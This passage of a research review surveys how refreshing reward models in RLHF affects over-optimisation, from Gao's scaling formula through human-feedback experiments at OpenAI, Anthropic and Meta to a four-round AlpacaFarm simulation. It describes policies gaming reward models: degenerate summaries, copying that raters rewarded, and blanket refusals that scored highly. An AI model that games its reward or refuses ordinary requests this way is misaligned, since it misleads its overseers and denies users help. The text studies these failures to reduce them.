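Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict what refreshing would do. Suppose developers train a policy over a total distance *d*, split into *k* equal stages, each with its own reward model. The original reward model serves for the first stage, so *k* reward models means *k* − 1 refreshes. If every stage follows the same curve, each one adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β log(*d*/*k*)) to the gold reward, and the total is

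$$R_k(d) = d\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The gain from refreshing is therefore β*d* log *k*. Setting the derivative to zero puts the new peak at *d* = *k* · *e*^(α/β − 1), which is *k* times as far out as before. The peak is also *k* times as high, because the whole curve is the original stretched *k*-fold in both directions.

If α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, values chosen for illustration, the gold reward with one reward model peaks at 0.74, when *d* = 7.39. If training continues to four times that distance, the gold reward falls to −1.14. With four reward models used in turn, it is 2.96 at that same distance.

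| Reward models used in turn | *d* at the peak | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at *d* = 29.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | −1.14 |
| 2 | 14.8 | 1.48 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 29.6 | 2.96 | 2.96 |
| 8 | 59.1 | 5.91 | 5.00 |

By this formula, any fixed number of refreshes only delays over-optimisation. With four reward models, the policy's gold reward peaks at *d* = 29.6 and falls back to zero at about *d* = 59 if developers keep training against the fourth. To keep the gold reward rising, they would have to refresh the reward model at least every 7.39 units of *d* for as long as they train.

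At a fixed distance, each doubling of the number of reward models adds the same amount to the predicted gold reward, here 2.05. The formula sets no limit on this, so enough refreshes would produce any gold reward, which cannot be right. The error arises because the curve's slope is infinite at zero, and very short stages use only the steepest part of the curve, where the formula is least reliable. Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some maximum *k*, and that finding the shortest stage for which it works needs further research.

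The prediction also assumes that α and β stay the same from one reward model to the next. Small changes in them can matter a lot because their ratio appears in an exponent. If α fell from 0.3 to 0.2 in a later stage, the most that stage could add would drop from 0.74 to 0.27, and the gain would peak after 2.72 units of *d* instead of 7.39. The coefficients could plausibly worsen, since an improved policy's outputs may be harder to tell apart. They could also improve as labels accumulate.

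Holding α constant also means that refreshing cannot reduce regressional Goodhart, or anything else that α captures. Gao and colleagues assumed this at the start, though they present it as a consequence of the formula. If a refresh corrected a causal error, such as a preference for padding, α would rise.

The other assumption is that distances add up, so that four stages of 7.39 take the policy 29.6 from its starting point. This is reasonable if the policy keeps moving in the same direction, as it seems to within a single training run. But a refresh often reverses part of an earlier change. If the new reward model penalises padding, the policy's answers get shorter again and it moves partly back towards its starting point. Its distance from the start would then be less than the sum of the stages.

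Gao and colleagues did not check their results against human raters, whose labels may not match what people really want. They also did not run RLHF with several refreshes, which they listed as future work. Wang and colleagues report that refreshing slowed over-optimisation in a later simulation, but with diminishing gains.

### Newer labels or more labels

Developers may still need to refresh a reward model even if they collect unlimited labels at the start. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward model can only approximate human judgement, the best approximation depends on which outputs the model is fitted to.

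Suppose raters prefer longer goldfish poems up to thirty lines and then lose patience, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. The fit slopes upwards if the training poems have eight to twenty lines, and a million more labels on such poems would only make the estimate of that slope more precise. Training on poems of sixty to ninety lines would produce a downward slope instead. Once the policy writes poems that long, developers need the downward slope, which they can only get from labels on long poems.

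Ackermann and colleagues propose a partial substitute for new labels. They refit the reward model at intervals on the old pairs, giving more weight to pairs whose texts the current policy is more likely to generate than the starting policy was. If both texts in a pair are now twice as probable, the pair gets four times the weight. Without any new labels, this produced better policies than standard RLHF on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

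The method works only while the old data contain texts like the new ones. At the peak in the worked example, the KL distance is 55 nats, so the policy is more than 10²³ times as likely as the starting policy to produce one of its own typical outputs. A sample of any practical size from the starting policy would contain nothing like them. At such distances, developers have to collect judgements on the new outputs.

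*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) works out how much a single large batch of comparisons can achieve, which Gao's experiment had not settled. It models optimisation as picking the best from a set of answers whose quality follows a normal distribution. The best of *N* such answers is on average no more than √(2 log *N*) standard deviations above the mean, and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* answers. Setting *N* = 2*M* gives a ceiling of 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000, so 500 times as many comparisons raise the ceiling by 37%.

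The KL distance *K* also limits the gain to at most √(2*K*) standard deviations. Combining the two limits, Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL distance developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats.

In their experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward rose with the square root of log *M*, as predicted, and the fit was close across proxy sizes and with noisy labels. For the smallest proxies, log *M* without the square root fitted equally well. In both cases, the returns to more labels diminish sharply.

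This makes the case for refreshing look stronger. By the same theory, going from 90,000 comparisons to 360,000 in a single batch raises the ceiling by about 6%. By Gao's formula, spending the same 360,000 labels on four reward models in turn would make the peak four times as high. The comparison is rough, because the two results come from different set-ups and the second is an extrapolation. But the theory doesn't rule out such a gain, because it assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without any information about quality. A refresh breaks that assumption, since earlier labels have shaped the policy that generates the new pairs. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive labelling open, along with tests on human preferences and on actual policy training.

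### When the score leaves something out

Gao's formula describes how the gold reward falls but doesn't explain why. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives an explanation for proxies that measure only some of the things people care about. In the paper's model, a human values *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot a proxy that covers only *J* of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

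Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. Optimisation shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the measured attributes. At first this raises the total, because those two were being neglected, and the total peaks at 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two fall to zero. The proxy has then more than doubled, from 6 to 14.1, while the total has fallen to 14.1, well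 below where it started.

The loss is limited in this example because resources run out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually brings the human's utility below any given level. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. The choice of attributes and the optimisation algorithm affect only how the utility falls.

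They then let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, much as developers refresh a reward model. On its own, this guarantees nothing. In the worst case the robot destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the human does best to switch it off immediately. To prove that updating helps, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on an attribute's *sensitivity*, which is how much utility the human gains for each unit of resources spent on it. Each period then brings an improvement under the following conditions:

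- The robot is efficient. It lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the attributes in the proxy, and wastes none of them.
- At each update, the proxy contains the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment. It values them exactly as the human does, with everything else held at its current level.
- The robot changes the world slowly enough, compared with the time between updates, that the state stays close to the one for which the human chose the proxy.
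- The human stops once the *J* + 1 highest sensitivities are equal, because no choice of *J* attributes is then clearly right.

The proof also requires smooth functions, diminishing returns to utility, non-decreasing costs, and a robot that does not interfere with the updates. Even then, it guarantees only improvement. To reach the best outcome, the robot must also keep every omitted attribute constant while it trades the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this would be hard to build.

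In the recommendation example, a human following these rules would start with the same proxy of revenue and engagement, since those are the neglected attributes, but would stop the system when all four attributes reached 5.

For reward models, the condition on speed limits how much developers can optimise the policy between refreshes. The condition on the proxy is harder to meet. Raters would have to notice what the policy's current outputs lack most, and their labels could show this only if the outputs within the new pairs differed in that quality.

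Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similarly bleak result for fixed objectives by counting the information a safe one must contain. They study agents that are rewarded only for outcomes and can bring about almost any reachable outcome. Because most outcomes turn out to be unreachable, designers must specify a long list of safe alternatives. The information required is roughly the amount needed to single out one safe outcome multiplied by the length of the list, which they argue is far more than anyone could supply in advance. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but they argue that the difficulty remains in an extension where similar outcomes can share a value.

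They also prove that limited optimisation against an imperfect objective can be better than none, which matches the rising part of Gao's curve. They note that developers can usually patch a particular failure once they have seen it, but that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance. They consider continual learning of human preferences a promising remedy, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe.

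### The curve in creative writing

Gao's experiment used general instructions and models from 2022. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov ran a similar experiment on short stories, with judges that give a verdict in words instead of a score (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs from LitBench, the collection of Reddit stories. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label other pairs of Reddit stories and trained smaller judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

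There were two kinds of smaller judge. *Answer-Only* judges stated only which story was better, and were trained to imitate the gold judge's verdicts. *Thinking* judges wrote out their reasoning first, and were trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for reaching the gold judge's verdict. Each judge then trained a policy, which wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge chose one, and direct preference optimisation used that choice to update the policy. The policy wrote new stories at every step, but the judge was never refreshed.

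Raychev and colleagues rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a lead of 126 points means winning about two thirds of comparisons. The run in which the Thinking judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters shows clear over-optimisation. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge would therefore prefer the stories from step 320 to those from step 460 about 85% of the time. Ratings in this experiment can jump by more than 100 points within ten steps, but this 302-point fall is much larger.

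Thinking judges were more accurate than Answer-Only judges at every size when tested on fixed pairs of Reddit stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the Answer-Only judge trained the better policy, as scored by the gold judge. The average lead at the peak was 126 points, and in five of the eight comparisons the lead was too large to be explained by chance in the matches. Policies trained by Answer-Only judges also lost less after their peak, an average of 60 points compared with 130 for those trained by Thinking judges.

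The same reversal appeared within the training of a single Thinking judge. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% before training to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained a better policy than the 300-step version. Although this is a single experiment, it matters for refreshing because developers who refit a reward model usually keep the version that agrees best with held-out labels, and that version may not train the best policy. It would be safer to train a policy briefly against each candidate and have people compare the results.

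Raychev and colleagues do not know what causes the reversal. The two kinds of judge differ in how they learned as well as how they answer, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. Thinking judges may learn arguments that lead to the right verdict on Reddit stories but fail on stories written by a trained policy. The gold judge may also be biased, since it is an Answer-Only model from the same family as the judges it ranks. No people rated the stories, but when a different and much larger model compared stories from the best policies, it preferred those from policies trained by Answer-Only judges in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

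The results on size agree better with the earlier work. Larger judges trained better policies, even when the judge was larger than the policy. Doubling the size of an Answer-Only judge was associated with a gain of about 136 points. With Thinking judges the gains were less regular, and the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the next largest. Gao found no such effect of policy size, but measured when the peak occurred by KL distance rather than training steps.

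Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point mostly raised the gold rating. The best gold rating was 357 with the strongest penalty in the main comparison and 1,122 with the weakest. These runs lasted only 260 steps, and the policies with strong penalties had barely moved and may have been on the rising part of the curve. The experiment does not test the log *k* prediction, because no judge was refitted.

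A policy could earn a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. At the peak of one run with an Answer-Only judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge saw only two stories at a time, so it could not penalise the repetition. Raters comparing two such stories in a refresh would miss it too, unless developers included stories from before training.

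## Early systems refreshed by real people, 2017 to 2023

A refresh can correct a fault only if raters notice it, and experiments that replace raters with a large model cannot show how often people notice faults. Between 2017 and 2023, developers at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta refreshed reward models with judgements from real people. They were mostly trying to build working systems, so many of their comparisons changed the amount of data or the model along with the timing of the labels. None of the comparisons varied only the number of refreshes, as a test of the log *k* prediction would require.

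### Games and simulated robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies on seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip in which better things happened. The team fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy against it. The contractors made 700 comparisons for each robotics task and 5,500 for each game, which took between half an hour and five hours.

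In this system, contractors compared clips of the current policy throughout training, and the reward model kept learning from their answers. They made most of the comparisons early. Once training had run twice as long, they made about half as many in the same amount of play. For the games, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new ones carried enough weight.

To test whether the timing of labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues also trained policies with labels collected only at the start. The number of labels was the same for the robots and nearly the same for the games (5,000 instead of 5,500). They describe the results as poor. In the table-tennis game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. An untrained player loses most points and wins few, so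 the early clips probably taught the reward model a lot about losing and little about winning.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of when labels are collected, but the labels came from a program rather than from people. The program knew the true score and always chose the better clip. The bizarre rallies therefore arose from a lack of labels on situations the policy later reached, not from human error.

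With real contractors, the uneven pace of work also became a problem. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. Often they worked no better than 40% fewer of the program's labels would have. The team suspected that the causes were mistakes, disagreements between contractors and uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels in short periods of training. Progress on one robotics task was irregular because a contractor had not kept to the usual schedule.

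### The copying that raters rewarded

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared labels that real raters gave only at the start of training with labels they gave throughout it. The team trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books, either cheerfully or with vivid physical description, and to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs.

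In the *offline* version, raters judged only outputs from the original model, before training began. In the *online* version, they kept judging outputs from the current policy during training, and the team refitted the reward model 19 times. Each refit started from scratch, using all the labels collected so far. With 60,000 labels in total, no more than about 3,200 new ones arrived between refits.

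The team then asked raters to compare outputs from the two versions on 1,024 texts per task, with three raters voting on each text.

| Task | Labels for each version | Texts on which the online version won |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts. Fresh labels made no real difference to the book passages. Ziegler and colleagues suggest these tasks need very little data. The researchers also held the policies to KL distances of 10 nats for cheerfulness and 6 for description, which may have kept the outputs close to ones the raters had already seen.

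This comparison isolates the effect of refreshing better than any other early one, because the starting model, the raters and the number of labels were the same. But training the same system twice can give quite different policies, and the team had to rely on single runs. On 60% of the Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000, although extra labels should not make a policy worse. Chance differences between runs may therefore be nearly as large as the advantage of fresh labels. That advantage is more credible because it appeared in both summarising tasks.

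A more serious doubt is what the raters were rewarding. The online policies mostly copied, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They also preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied unchanged, to the trained policy's summaries on 55% of Reddit posts and 60% of news articles.

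The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 and 29 of the policy's were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Raters may also have used copying as a shortcut, since spotting a copied sentence takes less time than checking a paraphrase.

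Refreshing could not correct this unintended preference for copying, because every new label came from people working under the same instructions. That preference may also have contributed to the 64% and 65% win rates. The researchers noticed that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries, and the raters who chose the winners followed the same instructions as those who had supplied the training labels.

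Continuous labelling also made it harder to catch careless raters before the reward model learned from their choices. When picking the best of four outputs, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with the hired raters less than half the time.

In one training run, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem after training had finished. They later suggested giving every rater a way to stop training, like the cord that workers can pull on a Toyota assembly line. They also decided to collect labels in batches, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained and then sampling from the new policy for the next batch.

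### Summaries optimised too far

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out that plan on Reddit posts, with models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. They also supervised the raters much more closely, with paid training, a shared chat room and regular feedback. When comparing pairs of summaries, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

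The copying largely went away. The larger trained policy took 46% of its summaries' word pairs in order from the post, compared with 49% for the model it started from. Better supervision of raters is a likely reason, but the team had also changed the model and started from one already trained on human-written summaries.

The reward model for summaries was retrained as labels accumulated, with no fixed timetable. Each new version was trained on all the labels collected so far, including new ones for summaries that had been more heavily optimised than those labelled for the previous version.

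| Reward model | Total labels | New labels | Largest KL distance of any policy in the new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | 10,790 | 0 (no optimisation) |
| Second | 41,914 | 31,124 | 1.2 nats (best of 8) |
| Third | 47,145 | 5,231 | 3.2 nats (best of 63) |
| Fourth | 64,709 | 17,564 | 19 nats (reinforcement learning) |

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could trust the third reward model by training a series of policies against it with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asking raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. The summaries improved at first. With more optimisation they got worse while the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao and colleagues later measured this over-optimisation curve with a model in place of the human raters.

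At a KL distance of 250 nats, the summaries were bizarre. A post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics became a complaint about a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby, ending with a plea for help. Posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a job search produced much the same text, with the same triple question marks and misspellings, though the gist of each post was still recognisable. The labels used to train the third reward model covered only policies within 3.2 nats of their starting point, so it had no training data on how people would judge such writing.

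About 12,000 of the 17,564 labels added for the fourth reward model involved summaries from policies trained against the third. The final policies moved only 14 to 18 nats from their starting points, within the range the new labels covered. Raters preferred the smaller final policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

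None of these results isolates the effect of refreshing, because the later reward models had more labels, cleaner data and better training settings as well as newer outputs. The published curve of decline covers only the third reward model, so it doesn't show how much further a policy could safely be optimised against the fourth. A bias towards length also remained after four rounds of labels. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, but the larger of the final reward models scored it higher only 63% of the time.

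The labels became less informative as the summaries improved. Two raters agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the larger model before reinforcement learning, and on about 60% of pairs from the trained policy, give or take several points. The reward model's agreement with raters also fell, from 70% to 62%. A later refresh may therefore need more labels than an earlier one to teach the reward model as much.

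The team also checked whether the raters' standards changed. Most batches had raters compare human-written summaries with summaries from the model before reinforcement learning. If their standards had shifted, how often they preferred one to the other would probably have changed too. It stayed roughly constant, which suggests that changes in the labels came from changes in the summaries.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

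In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) built a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and refreshed it with new human feedback on a regular schedule. Crowdworkers talked to it about any subject they liked and, at each turn, chose the more helpful of two replies.

Before the weekly rounds, the team looked for signs of over-optimisation without collecting new labels. They split their comparisons into halves, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and scored its replies with both. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores. This test can miss some over-optimisation, because two reward models trained on labels from the same raters can share the same mistakes.

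Bai and colleagues attributed the problem to a shortage of labels on high-scoring replies. About once a week for five weeks, they therefore let crowdworkers talk to the latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. This produced 22,000 comparisons, on top of 96,000 earlier ones about helpfulness. RLHF tends to make a policy's replies more alike, so they offered crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once, from different rounds and stages of training.

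Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistants trained with these weekly labels to earlier ones. But the newer assistants also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled comparison. It trained two policies with identical settings, each on 44,000 comparisons of replies. The first policy's data contained only replies by the original model. The second's came equally from three sources: replies by the original model, replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and replies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data. The team plotted its lead at various stages of training instead of giving a single figure.

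The experiment rules out the amount of data as the explanation. It supports dividing a fixed number of labels among a range of outputs, including optimised ones, instead of using them all on the original model's outputs. It cannot isolate the effect of the weekly rounds, because a third of the mixed data came from best-of-*n* selection, a milder way of obtaining optimised replies. Bai and colleagues also believe their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better for that reason alone.

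The reward model's predictions remained unreliable despite the refreshing. Even for the weekly policies, crowdworkers' preferences did not match the improvement it predicted, and the shift towards unfamiliar replies explained a significant part of the mismatch. The final reward model, trained on data from all three sources, was right on 74% of test pairs from the original model but only 67% of those from the weekly rounds. Better replies were harder to tell apart, as the OpenAI team had found with summaries.

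Anthropic needed a different kind of label to correct one exploit. Earlier in the project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. To collect data on harmful behaviour, the team had asked crowdworkers to provoke the assistant and pick the *more* harmful of its two replies. The reward model learned from these labels what to avoid, but it had few examples of thoughtful answers to sensitive questions, so it gave stock evasions very high scores.

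Bai and colleagues doubted that collecting more labels of the same sort would help, because a flat refusal is easy to learn and hard to beat when replies are judged only on harmlessness. They partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future. The weekly rounds included no labels on harmful behaviour, so they offer no evidence on whether fresh labels could have removed the exploit of refusing.

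The crowdworkers also missed some faults. Despite instructions that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, which they could have discovered with one click.

### Llama 2 and what developers disclose now

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its widely used chat model, describes collecting preference data in weekly batches. Lambert counts 14 stages of collection. Meta set aside 1,000 examples from each batch, which let it test the reward model on new data as well as old.

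According to Lambert, fresh batches of human labels can help because every model has its own habits of writing, so a reward model is more reliable during training if the outputs people label come from the current model or a close relative. He cites Llama 2 and early versions of Claude, whose developers found repeated rounds of RLHF useful, but says the need for labels on current outputs "is not well documented".

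Llama 2 adds little evidence on that point, because Meta measured how the reward model's accuracy changed as weekly data accumulated, so more labels and newer labels arrived together. Meta also argues that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. Raychev and colleagues' later experiment on short stories gives a reason for caution, since policies trained with the more accurate judges were usually worse.

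Regularly refreshing reward models with human feedback did not make long optimisation safe. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check" and warned that developers can't run RLHF for too long, because the model being trained soon learns to game the reward model (reposted in Willison, 2024).

The 2026 edition of Lambert's book gives the fullest general description of practice in 2025 and 2026. Companies that supply human labels still deliver them weekly, often over about six weeks, and developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Suppliers plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, so a developer cannot order labels at short notice when an exploit appears. A team whose training has gone badly may have to keep paying for judgements on outputs from a model it no longer trusts.

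Some applications also collect preferences from their users by asking them to choose between two replies or give a thumbs up or down. Depending on the application, these choices may train the next model or only help to evaluate it. OpenAI has acknowledged training on thumbs-up data from ChatGPT.

Much less is publicly known about how developers combine these sources. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. NVIDIA has released large sets of human preferences, HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference, but according to Lambert no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many newer teams avoid the cost of collecting human preferences by using labels from AI models or reward models that others have already trained.

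He also writes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is not publicly known. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much a refitted reward model reflects new human judgements rather than labels from another language model.

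## Four rounds of refreshing in a controlled simulation

In 2025 three researchers published the first systematic study of over-optimisation in iterated RLHF. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained policies for four rounds, fitting a new reward model in each, and repeated most variants with eight random seeds. Tracking the gold reward through a single four-round run required scoring about 160,000 answers.

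### The set-up

The study used AlpacaFarm, a public benchmark for simulating RLHF on everyday instructions, such as sorting a chair, a knife and a fork into furniture and kitchen items. The policy had 410 million parameters and had already learned from demonstrations. The reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs. The gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

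In each round, the policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the labels. They then trained the policy against that reward model for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty was so weak that a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost only 0.02 points of reward, which let the researchers observe what happened well past the peak.

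Developers who refresh a reward model have to make three choices, and the study varied each of them:

- **Labels.** The reward model can learn from all the labels so far, from the latest round's only, or from a sample drawn equally from every round.
- **Reward models.** The policy can train against the newest reward model or against a combination of those from all rounds.
- **Starting point.** The policy can go back to where it began, carry on from where it stopped, or start from somewhere in between.

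### Old labels and new ones

With only the first reward model, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its original starting point. By the fourth round, policies kept a positive gold reward at those distances whichever labels the researchers used. In all these runs, the policy restarted from that point each round. The averages at large distances include only the runs that went that far, so they are less certain than those at smaller distances.

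The runs that used only the latest labels are the clearest evidence that refreshing works. Their final reward model was trained on no more labels than the first one, so its advantage came from which outputs the labels covered. Ziegler and colleagues had found a similar advantage with human raters, but only in single runs. This variant had four seeds instead of eight, which is still better than a single run.

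Keeping all the labels worked better still, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all of them had four times as many labels as the others, which the researchers think explains its lead. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest labels alone. Choosing the sample so that each instruction appeared exactly once made little further difference.

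Old labels may also matter because a restarted policy begins by writing ordinary answers again. A reward model fitted only to heavily optimised answers then has to guide the policy through kinds of answers it was not trained on. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward model trained alongside one policy could fail to train a new one from scratch. Their experiments used small simulated environments, and the severity of the failure depended partly on which behaviour the training data covered.

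The length of training matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used repaired reward functions to train new policies in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. The new policies did almost as well as possible in all three, but in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers used while repairing the reward. Every round of the AlpacaFarm study had the same number of steps, so its results may overstate how well refreshing would work for a developer who refreshes during short runs and then trains a final policy for much longer.

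### Combining reward models

Using several reward models together, as an *ensemble*, is a popular defence against over-optimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested it without refreshing. They trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random seed. Such models tend to give different scores to unfamiliar outputs, and a difference is a sign that one of the scores may be too high.

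Suppose four of the models give a goldfish poem a score of 3 and the fifth gives it 8. The mean is 4. *Worst-case optimisation* uses the lowest score, which is 3. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$R(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, R_i(x,y) - \lambda\, \text{Var}_i\, R_i(x,y)$$

The variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 the poem scores 2. A second poem that all five models score at 3.5 would lose to the first under the mean but beat it under both more cautious rules.

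Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the pairs to imitate disagreement among raters, then picked the best of up to 12,500 answers. The mean led to over-optimisation, but the two cautious rules did not. All three ended with a gold reward up to about 75% higher than single reward models achieved on average. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the gold reward considerably.

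Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers also refresh the reward model. In the AlpacaFarm study, they helped less. With 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores of the reward models from all rounds did not clearly improve on using the newest one. Averaging their parameters produces a single model that takes less compute to run, but this helped only at intermediate distances.

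One likely reason is that the members of this ensemble had learned from different rounds. If three older models still overrate padding by 4 points and the newest no longer does, the average overrates it by 3. Taking the lowest score would avoid that error. With the larger reward models, averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better, and by the fourth round they came close to keeping all the labels.

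No ensemble can correct an error that all its members share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found exploits that survived because all the reward models made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that good ensembles reduce reward hacking, but that it persists when the members share errors. Refreshing gives the members different labels, but the 70-million-parameter models in the AlpacaFarm study all started from the same pretrained model.

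### Where the policy starts again

Where policies started each round had the largest effect. Policies that went back to the original starting point over-optimised least and reached the highest gold reward. Policies that continued from the end of the previous round over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Bad labels can't explain this failure, because the restarted policies improved every round with labels chosen in the same way.

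The researchers also tried interpolation, which sets each of the policy's parameters between its original value and its latest one. The interpolated policies improved steadily, especially with the larger reward model, but had not caught up with the restarted ones by the fourth round. The runs that had over-optimised most severely did not recover with interpolation.

The researchers attribute the failure of the continued policies to a loss of *entropy*, meaning that their outputs had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the policy writes, which in this study was 256 answers per batch. If one answer in six is concise, a new reward model that favours concise answers has about 43 of them to reward in each batch. If padding has become so habitual that only one answer in 100,000 is concise, such an answer appears about once in 390 batches, so even a reward model that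 judges padding correctly has almost nothing to reward.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, prove that something similar can happen even when the reward is correct from the start. They measure a policy's *coverage* by how many answers it has to write, on average, to produce one of the best. In their example, the starting policy needs at most six. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm then raises the average reward at every step, but the best answer becomes exponentially rarer because a merely good answer crowds it out, so progress stalls for a very long time.

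A KL penalty measured from the starting policy is too weak to protect the rare best answer if it is weak enough to let the policy become nearly optimal. Huang and colleagues show that developers can avoid the collapse by using a strong penalty and regularly updating its reference point to the most recent policy. But their proof assumes that the reward never changes. After a refresh changes the reward, the most recent policy may be the over-optimised one, and a strong penalty would then make its faults harder to correct.

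Developers could also go back to a version of the policy from before the damage. *Long-MDR* (2026), on training AI research agents, describes doing this when the policy's outputs keep getting less varied and its reward has stopped rising. The developers restore the last version saved before the collapse and resume training with a lower learning rate and a larger bonus for variety. Waiting for the reward to stop rising would miss much over-optimisation of a learned reward model, since the proxy reward often keeps rising.

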